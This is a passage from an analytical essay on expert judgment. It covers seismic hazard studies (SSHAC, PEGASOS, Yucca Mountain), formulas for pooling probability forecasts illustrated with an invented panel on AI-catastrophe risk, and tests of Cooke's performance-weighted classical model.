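Klügel had expected the method to overstate the hazard, but the new data did not lower the median. This is only modest evidence against him, because the teams started from the earthquake sources they had defined for PEGASOS. The narrower range supports the regulator's view that research could remove some of the uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew a related lesson from the original study, whose site-response panel had used judgment to estimate soil properties that engineers could have measured. The commission advises against using experts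 in place of data that are reasonably obtainable.

ENSI nevertheless rejected the refined results. ENSI (2015) praised the project's new data and methods but found its treatment of earthquake sources "deficient and not acceptable". ENSI wrote in 2016 that people recognised only late in the project that changes to the source models greatly affected the hazard, and by then the experts could no longer question or confirm their assessments. Abrahamson and Coppersmith dispute this. They list workshops and meetings from September 2008 at which the teams discussed the new catalogue, followed by about 18 months of calculations at the teams' request.

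The disagreement was also about what the experts were supposed to represent. For some source zones, the four teams' distributions for the largest possible earthquake barely overlapped. ENSI's reviewers took this as a sign that the teams had not captured the view of the informed community. Abrahamson and Coppersmith answered that no SSHAC study has to represent a "community view", and that each team need only produce a model it can defend. They added that the teams had drawn different source zones, which made the comparison less meaningful.

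The reviewers had relied on the 1997 report, while the project leaders had relied on the 2012 guidelines, which had already proposed that teams represent technically defensible interpretations instead of the community's views. The reviewers had a point under the 1997 wording. If four teams are estimating the views of one community, they should get similar answers, and a lack of overlap suggests that at least one has misjudged those views. Under the newer wording, the same result may just show that the evidence supports several readings. The change of target therefore removed one of the few internal checks on whether a team had succeeded.

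Abrahamson and Coppersmith also pointed out that their results closely matched a 2015 model that the Swiss Seismological Service had developed independently. ENSI then combined the Service's source model with the rest of the refinement project's model. ENSI reports that this hybrid mostly gave higher hazard estimates than either original model.

That outcome suggests that the two models agreed partly because their differences cancelled out. Suppose hazard were simply a source factor, for the earthquakes, multiplied by a ground-motion factor, for the shaking they cause. If one model had 2 × 3 and the other 3 × 2, both would give 6, but multiplying the higher factor from each would give 9.

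The operators asked ENSI to use the refinement project's results anyway. ENSI (2016) refused, noting that even under the American guidance, full compliance with the procedure does not guarantee a regulator's acceptance. The same authority had judged PEGASOS mostly favourably, so the procedure may help persuade regulators but does not do so reliably.

### Do repeated studies agree?

Hazard models routinely give different estimates for the same place, as Silva, Marzocchi and Pinho (2024) note in *Methods for evaluating the significance and importance of differences*. The SSHAC committee hoped a better procedure would reduce these differences.

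The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested the procedure in the late 1990s at two nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and the project's report appeared in 2002. The organisers had the experts work as a team to look for common ground and identify their true disagreements, rather than collecting a separate assessment from each. They also tried to determine whether the remaining disagreements affected the hazard at the two sites, since analysts might be able to leave unimportant ones out of the final calculation. The commission says experts usually reach some common ground after such discussions, but agreement alone does not show whether they learned from each other or merely deferred.

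The best evidence of stability comes from Yucca Mountain. In 1996 a panel of ten experts estimated the probability that a volcano would disrupt the proposed waste repository. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later worried that new data might change the answer, and the Department of Energy commissioned a new analysis. It appeared in 2008 and was the first repeat of a Level 4 study at the same site. The experts asked for new boreholes to investigate magnetic anomalies that might be buried volcanoes, and used the findings in their models. After 12 years of new data and methods, the center, body and range of the new estimate were all very similar to those of the original.

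But the committee had defined success as different groups independently getting overlapping results, and six of the eight experts on the new panel had also served on the old one. The returning experts may have been right both times, or they may have remained attached to their earlier views, so a fresh panel would have provided a stronger test.

No comparably direct test exists for most sites, but researchers can compare how much uncertainty different studies report. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) covers 30 site studies, all but one for nuclear facilities. Fourteen of the 30 followed the SSHAC guidelines. For each study, the paper uses the percentiles of the estimated shaking at a given annual probability to calculate the standard deviation of the logarithm of shaking. A value of 0.5 means that the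 84th percentile is about 2.7 times the 16th.

Most values fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with no clear pattern across SSHAC levels. Level 3 studies had slightly higher average uncertainty than studies outside the SSHAC framework and varied less from one another. Two outliers accounted for part of that difference, including a Livermore study with values of 0.9 to 1.2, roughly double the average. In the review file that *Seismica* published with the article, a reviewer called the lack of variation with SSHAC level surprising.

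These figures weaken Klügel's claim that the SSHAC process inflates uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas cite earlier work on Beznau, one of the four Swiss sites, which found uncertainty values of 0.35 to 0.57 for PEGASOS and its refinement. Two national studies and one regional study gave comparable uncertainty for the same site. However, almost all hazard analyses now use logic trees, so the comparison can't show whether logic trees themselves inflate uncertainty.

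The figures also provide little evidence that the elaborate procedure improves the estimates. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that strict regulation, and the influence of SSHAC ideas on other studies, may have made the two groups of studies similar. If so, the sixteen other studies are a poor control group. The figures measure only the width of the range, so a study could have a typical width and be centred on the wrong value. There is no correct width to aim for, either. Another reviewer of the article made much the same point as the 1997 panel, that epistemic uncertainty depends on the complexity of the model.

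### Comparing estimates with earthquakes

Klügel had also claimed that Swiss records of seismic activity and ground motion could not explain the PEGASOS results. Wang (2005), in a *Comment on J.U. Klügel's* paper, shared his dissatisfaction with the results but rejected the comparison with historical records. A hazard estimate adds up contributions from many possible earthquakes, whereas a historical record describes the shaking from particular ones. Wang quotes a seismologist's warning about St. Louis, where hazard maps include earthquakes closer to the city than those of 1811–1812. The shaking observed in those years therefore can't directly confirm or refute the maps.

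However, a hazard estimate implies how often shaking should exceed a given level, and in principle analysts can count how often it has. But the relevant shaking is very rare. According to Wang, Swiss earthquake records go back about 2,200 years. Suppose they showed exactly how hard the ground had shaken at one plant site throughout that time, though they actually show far less. If a study correctly gives a certain level of shaking an annual probability of one in 10,000, there is an 80% chance that the record contains no such shaking. If the study overstates the hazard threefold and the true probability is one in 30,000, the chance is 93%, so a record without such shaking would barely help to distinguish a sound study from a badly wrong one.

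Combining the records of a hundred sites with 50 years of measurements each gives 5,000 site-years of data. Shaking with an annual probability of one in 475 should occur about ten times in such a record, which could reveal a large error in the estimates at that level. Shaking with an annual probability of one in 10,000 should occur only 0.5 times on average. Neighbouring sites also shake in the same earthquakes, so the record contains less independent evidence than 5,000 site-years from unrelated sites would.

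Analysts can therefore test hazard models best for fairly frequent shaking, while the risk to a nuclear plant comes mostly from shaking with an annual probability of one in 10,000 or less. Passing such a test would be encouraging, but estimates of rare shaking depend on judgments that the test hardly checks, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce. The catalogue for Basel contains only one moderate-to-large earthquake, in 1356, and Abrahamson and Coppersmith acknowledge that experts had to judge how far they could extrapolate the rate of smaller earthquakes to large ones.

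The evidence is strongest that the estimates are stable, which was one of the committee's main goals, although the people who repeated the studies were rarely independent of those who did the originals. The evidence is mixed on whether regulators will accept the results. For the rare events that matter most, nobody has shown that representing the informed community, or its defensible interpretations, produces accurate probabilities.

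## Does each aim need its own arithmetic?

A seismic integrator may question experts for months before settling on a pooled distribution. Someone combining survey answers on AI risk usually has only a list of percentages and has to choose a formula. Budnitz and colleagues liked that anyone can check a formula's logic, but they thought mathematical models were not advanced enough to include every important factor.

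The choice of formula matters most when the answers are far apart. Suppose ten experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. These answers are invented, but real ones range at least as widely. Common formulas give pooled probabilities from 1.5% to 18.4%.

### Four formulas

An opinion pool is a formula that turns several probabilities into one. The most common is the mean, or linear opinion pool. If expert *i* gives the probability *p*ᵢ, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, the pooled probability is:

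*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

In a simple average every weight is 1/*n*, whereas Cooke's method sets the weights by performance.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if the number of experts is even.

The geometric mean of odds starts from each expert's odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The analyst multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

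*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and then *P* = *O*/(1 + *O*)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), gives the same answer. On this log-odds scale, 50% is zero, 10% is −2.2, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9. The step from 1% to 0.1% is therefore almost as large as the step from 10% to 1%, whereas on the ordinary probability scale it is a tenth as large.

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%, commonly by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor *d* greater than 1. The ten experts' average log-odds is −2.80, so a factor of 1.5 gives −4.19, or a probability of 1.5%.

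The table gives the results for the whole panel, and for the nine experts who remain if the highest or the lowest drops out.

| Formula | All ten | Without the 90% expert | Without the 0.1% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.4% | 10.4% | 20.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, extremized with *d* = 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answers. The experts who said 50% and 90% account for three quarters of the total, and removing one of them nearly halves the mean. The outlying expert in the Livermore study had so much influence for the same reason.

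The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends. It would have fallen from 5.8% to 3.7% if the lowest expert had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 18.4%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, unless another expert answers 100%, in which case it is undefined. AI researchers gave both answers in the 2023 survey, so an analyst has to replace them with less extreme values. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) used 0.1% and 99.9%, but different replacements could change the result considerably.

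### Which results describe the panel?

The median describes the panel, since half the experts gave 5% or less and half gave 5% or more, but it doesn't show how widely their answers vary. If the four highest answers had all been 90%, the median would still have been 5%, even though four experts in ten would have considered a catastrophe very likely. A study that aims to represent the community's opinion should therefore also report that the middle six answers run from 1% to 20%, and the whole panel from 0.1% to 90%.

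The mean also describes the panel, but people can easily misread it because seven of the ten experts gave a lower figure.

The extremized figure of 1.5% doesn't describe the panel's opinion, since seven of the ten members gave a higher probability. The analyst reached this lower figure by assuming that the group knows more than any of its members, which may be a good assumption for a forecast. The geometric mean of odds happens to be close to the median here, so it could serve as a rough centre of opinion, but its supporters mainly recommend it for its accuracy.

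The mean can also serve as a forecast. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that it is the right choice if one expert has the correct model and nobody can tell which. For example, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. If one group is right and each is equally likely to be that group, the probability is the mean of their estimates, about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%.

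One reply to the essay objects to the mean with a lottery example. Nine people say a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make tickets an excellent investment. Another reply defends the mean with the same numbers, but here people are estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them infer from the sequence's length that the chance is tiny. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. An analyst who sees only the ten numbers can't tell these cases apart.

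The best formula for a forecast also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the event occurs, the logarithmic score penalises a forecaster much more for saying 0.01% than for saying 1%, whereas the Brier score hardly distinguishes the two.

Suppose two experts estimate a risk at 10% and 50%, and an analyst could pick one of them at random to trust. Under the Brier score, using the mean of 30% improves on that strategy's average score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other figure guarantees as much. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds, which gives 25%, guarantees the largest improvement. This is an argument for using the geometric mean for rare catastrophes, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters.

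### Why an average can be too cautious

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use an example to show why pooling depends on what the forecasters know. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone picks one at random. Two forecasters each see the result of one flip, then estimate the probability that the coin is two-headed. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3, because the two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads.

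If both forecasters watched the same flip, the pooled probability should also be 2/3. But if they watched separate flips and both saw heads, it should be 4/5, because the second head doubles the odds again. Each forecaster reports 2/3 in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

With separate flips, each forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.167. The mean of their forecasts does better, at 0.139, but someone who saw both flips would score 0.100. Unless it is 0, the mean is too close to 1/2. When it is 2/3, the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When it is 1/3, one forecaster must have seen tails, so the coin is never two-headed. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, even if each forecaster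 uses their own information well.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, identify two causes of excessive caution. One is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose considered view is 2% might carelessly say 10%, eight points too high, but cannot give an answer eight points too low. Random errors therefore push the mean towards 50%, but not the median or, arguably, the average log-odds.

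The other cause affects all three. Each forecaster moderates their estimate to allow for what they don't know, and an average preserves that caution even if the group knows much more. If many people all say 60% for different reasons, someone who knows that their reasons differ can be much more confident than 60%.

### Evidence from scored forecasts

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested an extremized average of log-odds on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. It was more accurate than several widely used formulas, but the data left the best extremizing factor uncertain, with plausible values from about 1.2 to 3.9. For the invented panel on AI catastrophe, those values would give pooled estimates from about 3.4% down to 0.002%.

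In 2021 forecasting enthusiasts compared the formulas on 899 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus. They gave more weight to recent forecasts, and obtained these Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Formula | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| Mean, extremized with *d* = 1.6 | 0.112 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with *d* = 1.55 | 0.111 |

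The share of questions that resolved "yes" was 36%, and giving that answer every time would have scored 0.230. All five formulas did far better, and the differences between them are fairly small. Much of the geometric mean's advantage seems to come from being more extreme than the ordinary mean, because extremizing both almost closes the gap. Giving recent forecasts extra weight helped more than changing the formula. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130.

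The extremized scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the testers chose the factors after seeing how the questions had resolved. In an earlier test on about 850 questions, extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 barely changed its Brier score and worsened its logarithmic score. Metaculus forecasters were also clearly underconfident before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards, so a factor that suited the older forecasts could make newer ones too extreme.

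Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar compared four formulas for pooling forecasts, using forecasts by 44 superforecasters about 123 events, of which 23 happened. The mean was the least accurate, and the geometric mean of odds did better. Their own formula, which estimates from the forecasts how much information people share, was the most accurate. It assumes that everyone starts from 50%, that better-informed people move further from it, and that people with the same information give similar answers.

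Other tests suggest smaller gains. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) pooled the predictions of three statistical models for about a million mortgages and 73,000 used-car purchases. The best formula improved on the mean's logarithmic score by roughly 1% in each case. It made the average more extreme about four times in five, and less extreme the rest of the time. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many pooling methods on three sets of human forecasts. Most of the methods beat the mean and the median, but their accuracy was very similar.

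This evidence favours the geometric mean of odds over the ordinary mean for forecasting, and supports some extremizing when a group has a record of underconfidence. But it all comes from questions that have resolved, so it can't show how much to extremize estimates of AI catastrophe.

### When experts share their information

Extremizing makes most sense when experts know different things. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information can reverse the correction. In one of their examples, two experts estimate the probability that a borrower will default. Each started with no idea of the default rate and has seen two past borrowers. An expert who started this way and has seen *k* defaults among *m* borrowers should estimate the probability of default as (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2).

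Suppose the first expert saw two defaults and says 75%, while the second saw one and says 50%. The mean is 62.5%. What the pooled probability should be depends on which borrowers they saw:

- If they saw four different borrowers, there were three defaults among the four, and the pooled probability should be 4/6, or about 67%.
- If they had one borrower in common, there were two defaults among three borrowers, and it should be 3/5, or 60%.

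In the first case the analyst should extremize the mean, and in the second the analyst should move it back towards 50%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give a formula for the size of the correction. Suppose that each of *n* forecasters has a small part of the relevant information, and that any two of them share a proportion λ of what they know. The right extremizing factor, on a scale very similar to log-odds, is then close to:

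*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)λ)

For ten forecasters, the extremizing factor is 10 if they share no information, 1.8 if they share half of it, and 1.1 if they share 90%. If they share all of it, the factor is 1, which means no extremizing. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters, who exchange information as they work, often need little or no extremizing.

Experts on AI catastrophe probably share much of their information, which suggests an extremizing factor not far above 1. Most of them draw on the same published arguments and test results, although staff at AI companies also know things that outsiders do not. But the experts' answers differ enormously, which would imply little shared information under a model like that of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar. The model treats two readings of the same evidence as different information. This is reasonable if each reading captures part of the truth, but if one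 side has misunderstood the problem, its answers add little information that would justify extremizing.

There is also a question of where to extremize from. Moving away from 50% is natural only if people would say 50% before they had any evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% there is bolder than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. They define extremizing as moving away from the base rate instead. If *L* is the average log-odds and *L*₀ the log-odds of the base rate, the extremized value is:

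*L*₀ + *d*(*L* − *L*₀)

This makes a large difference to the panel on AI catastrophe. Extremizing from 50% with a factor of 1.5 lowers the panel's geometric mean from 5.8% to 1.5%. But if the experts all started from a base rate of 1%, their evidence has on balance raised their estimates, and extremizing from 1% with the same factor gives 13%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example, in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. The pooled probability should be 10% if they started from 50%, but 50% if they started from 10%.

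Forecasters in Phoenix can calculate a base rate from weather records. But people dispute the base rate for AI catastrophe, so an analyst who extremizes the pooled estimate may not know which way to move it.

### What no formula can do

Some desirable properties of a pooling formula conflict with others. One such property is consistency between related questions. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and that each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds assigns each event about 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. An analyst can scale the figures up to 33.3%, but then the estimate for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. The ordinary mean gives 33.3% without scaling.

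The ordinary mean handles new evidence inconsistently, because the result depends on whether the update comes before or after pooling. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and then everyone learns something that multiplies the odds by four. If the analyst pools first and updates the mean of 30%, the result is 63%. If the experts update first, they say 31% and 80%, and the mean is 55%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 57% in either order.

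A pooling formula should ideally return the panel's view when everyone agrees, pool each event using only the probabilities for that event, and give the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling. Mathematicians have proved that when there are three or more possible outcomes, the only formula that always does all three copies one chosen expert and ignores the rest. An analyst therefore has to decide which property to give up, and the choice may depend on whether the aim is to describe opinion or to forecast.

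### Why spread is not uncertainty

Experts may agree closely because they share a bias, as the ten builders did. Readers often judge the pooled answer's uncertainty by the spread of expert answers, so a shared bias can lead them to underestimate it.

Treating opinions as data helps show how much this matters. Lichtendahl and colleagues trace the idea to Winkler (1968) and to Morris (1974), who later sat on the SSHAC committee. An expert's probability expresses what the expert knows, but "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information", as Morris put it. On this view an expert is like a measuring instrument, and the analyst has to ask how large the expert's errors are and whether other experts share them.

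Suppose that 25 experts forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone. Each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 years, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. If a single expert's error has a variance of 1, the part that everyone shares has variance *r* and the individual part has variance 1 − *r*. Averaging over *n* experts divides the individual variance by *n* but leaves the shared part as it was:

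- variance of the average's error = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*
- visible variance among the answers = 1 − *r*

The shared part does not appear in the visible variance because it moves all the answers equally and in the same direction. For 25 experts, the standard deviations are as follows.

| Correlation *r* | Error of the average | Visible spread | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
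| 0 | 2.0 years | 10.0 years | 25 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 years | 8.4 years | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 years | 7.1 years | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 8.4 years | 5.5 years | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 years | 3.2 years | 1.1 |

As the correlation rises, the experts appear to agree more closely while their average gets less accurate. The average is more accurate than a reader would infer from the spread when the correlation is 0.3, and less accurate when it is 0.7.

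Larger panels help little when experts' errors are correlated. A panel of *n* experts is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. This is the same expression as the extremizing factor above, with *r* in place of λ. If the correlation is 0.3, 1,321 researchers are worth about 3.3 independent experts, and 25 researchers are worth about 3.0.

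An analyst can't work out the correlation between experts' errors from their answers to a single question. A spread of 5.5 years in those answers could come from experts whose individual errors are typically 10 years and strongly correlated, in which case their average is typically off by 8.4 years. It could also come from experts with independent errors of typically 5.5 years, whose average is typically off by only 1.1 years. To tell these cases apart, the analyst would need the same experts' answers to many questions that have since resolved.

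If the range of expert estimates narrows after a workshop merely because the experts deferred to each other, the average is hardly more accurate than before.

Experts in a seismic study also state their own uncertainty. Suppose the 25 experts in the example each give an honest distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, and an analyst takes the linear pool of these distributions. The pool has a standard deviation of about 13 years if the correlation is 0.3, and about 11 years if it is 0.7. Both are wider than the error of the average, so the pool is underconfident as a forecast. It is reasonable as a description of the community, since it covers everything the experts consider possible. Experts often state ranges that are too narrow, which may offset some of the excess width.

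### When the aims coincide

Even if the experts on a large panel have no common bias and make independent errors, the two aims can lead to different central figures if the experts haven't shared their evidence. Unshared evidence is a reason to extremize the pooled estimate when the aim is the best calibrated belief.

In the SSHAC idea of an informed community, experts study the same data and learn from each other, so an analyst who managed to represent that community would have less reason to extremize than one who worked from a raw poll. But those experts may also come to share the same errors.

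Even if the two aims lead to the same central estimate, they generally need different ranges. In the example with 25 experts, the visible spread matches the typical error of the average only if the correlation is about 0.49. The spread overstates the uncertainty in the average when the correlation is lower and understates it when the correlation is higher.

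## Does weighting experts by their record improve accuracy?

Besides choosing a pooling formula, an analyst who wants an accurate forecast can give more weight to experts who did well on other questions, if the experts have such a record. Roger Cooke, whose principle Klügel invoked against PEGASOS, developed a method for this called the classical model. Forecasting tournaments use records more crudely, by keeping the best performers and dropping everyone else.

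Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call the aim of the seismic guidance a census, because it weights experts by how well they represent the field. Their own aim is "rational consensus", in which a group agrees on a pooling method before anyone knows the result. The method must test the experts against observations, and nobody has to adopt the result as a personal opinion.

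### How the classical model works

The analyst first writes seed questions about the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016.

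Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 50, 150 and 600 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, an even chance that it is below 150, and a 5% chance that it is above 600. The true number was 200, which is between this expert's median and 95th percentile.

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins at rates of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. For 20 seed questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern with

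*D* = 2 × Σ *n*ᵢ ln(*n*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of true answers in bin *i* and *e*ᵢ is the expected number. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. (It is a p-value from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

| True answers in each bin | Inside the 90% range | *D* | Calibration score |
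|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 8, 1 | 18 of 20 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | 18 of 20 | 8.7 | 0.03 |

The score falls steeply as an expert's ranges get too narrow. The expert in the last row gives ranges that contain the right number of answers, but their medians are usually too low.

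A calibrated expert may still tell the analyst very little, as when a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain every morning. The model also scores information, which is how tightly an expert concentrates probability. In the simplest version, the score for one question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the bin's probability (5% or 45%) and *r*ᵢ is the share of the full range that the bin covers. The full range extends slightly beyond the lowest and highest values among the experts' answers and the true answer. If it runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

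An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, provided that calibration is above a cut-off. Experts below the cut-off get no weight. For example:

- expert A has calibration 0.6 and information 1.0, and so scores 0.6;
- expert B has calibration 0.2 and information 1.5, and so scores 0.3;
- expert C has calibration 0.001 and information 3.0, and so scores 0.003.

With a cut-off of 0.05, A gets two thirds of the weight, B gets one third and C gets none. With a cut-off of 0.5, A gets all the weight. The analyst tries the possible cut-offs, keeps the one whose pooled distribution scores best on the seed questions, and uses the resulting weights in a linear pool for the target questions.

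Calibration affects an expert's weight far more than information does, because calibration scores can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight. When clients object, Cooke and Goossens tell them that the knowledge of an expert who received no weight was already available from the other experts.

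### Tests against equal weights

Most experts do badly on calibration. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) found that only 133 of 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. If all had been perfectly calibrated, about 95% would have scored above that level. But most panels included at least one expert who did, so weighting experts by their record might help.

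Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights by multiplying each pooled distribution's calibration and information scores. Performance weights did better in 44 of the 45 studies. However, the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them, so this in-sample result can't prove that performance weights do better on new questions.

The best test would use the target questions, but their answers are seldom known in time. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, examined how Cooke's model performs out of sample by leaving out one seed question at a time and using the others to predict it. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result at least that good being expected about one time in five if the two methods were equally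 good.

*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) suggested that leaving out one question at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage. Removing a question increases the relative weight of experts who answered it badly, and the test then scores them on that question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates this with two experts who put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's record looks better and earns four times the weight of the second. The pooled probability of heads rises to 68%, so the removed tail gets only 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the pool always gives 32% to the outcome being scored, whereas with equal weights it would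 give 50% to either outcome of a new toss.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke calculates that this would happen by chance about once in 800 times, but that figure overstates the evidence because both comparisons in a study involve the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and won one of the two in the remaining two studies. A result at least as good as nine to two would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

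Other leave-one-out tests gave mixed results. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but they found none across 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009). Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original database.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies. Cooke (2013) reports in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that performance weights did better in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies and preferred to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, because smaller sets gave unstable weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended this test to 49 studies.

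| Analysis | Questions that tested the weights | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | The same ones that set them | 44 of 45 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | The same ones that set them | 32 of 33 studies |
| Clemen | One left out at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | The other half | 20 of 26 half-studies |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible remainder | 45 of 62 studies |
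| Colson and Cooke | The remaining 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | The remaining 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

These results are not independent, since the sets of studies overlap and Cooke took part in most of the analyses. The in-sample tests also overstated the method's advantage. For the 33 newer studies, the performance-weighted score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted score in sample but only 1.4 times out of sample. Still, performance weights beat equal weights in a clear majority of comparisons in every large test that left out more than one question at a time.

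Performance weights had the higher combined score because their ranges were narrower and so more informative, not because they were better calibrated. In the out-of-sample test on 49 studies, their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5.) Narrower ranges help a planner who has to pay for every extra metre of sea wall, but someone guarding against a rare disaster might prefer the wider and slightly more reliable range.

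Cooke and colleagues also checked how close the pooled medians came to the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of an equal-weighted pool of the experts' full distributions. For the beef question, the average of 48 medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true value of 200. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling whole distributions. Performance weighting reduced the typical error by only about another 12%, and this comparison was in-sample.

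### Can a few questions identify the better experts?

Bolger and Rowe (2015) reopened the debate in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) explains that opponents of performance weighting think stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure. Bolger and Rowe recommended that experts discuss their disagreements rather than be weighted by performance. They also called for experiments to compare the methods and for tests on the actual target questions.

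Small sets of seed questions make it harder to tell well-calibrated experts from overconfident ones. Cooke's own simulations compare a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten.

The resulting weights can be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for all 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. The researchers accept that such tests validate the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study. Economists have found a similar problem with statistical forecasts, where simple averages often beat supposedly optimal weights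 because analysts can't estimate the weights precisely.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are only luck. For each study, they created 1,000 panels of imaginary experts by randomly reassigning the real experts' answers to each seed question. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the scrambled panels' averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three studies or so expected from luck alone.

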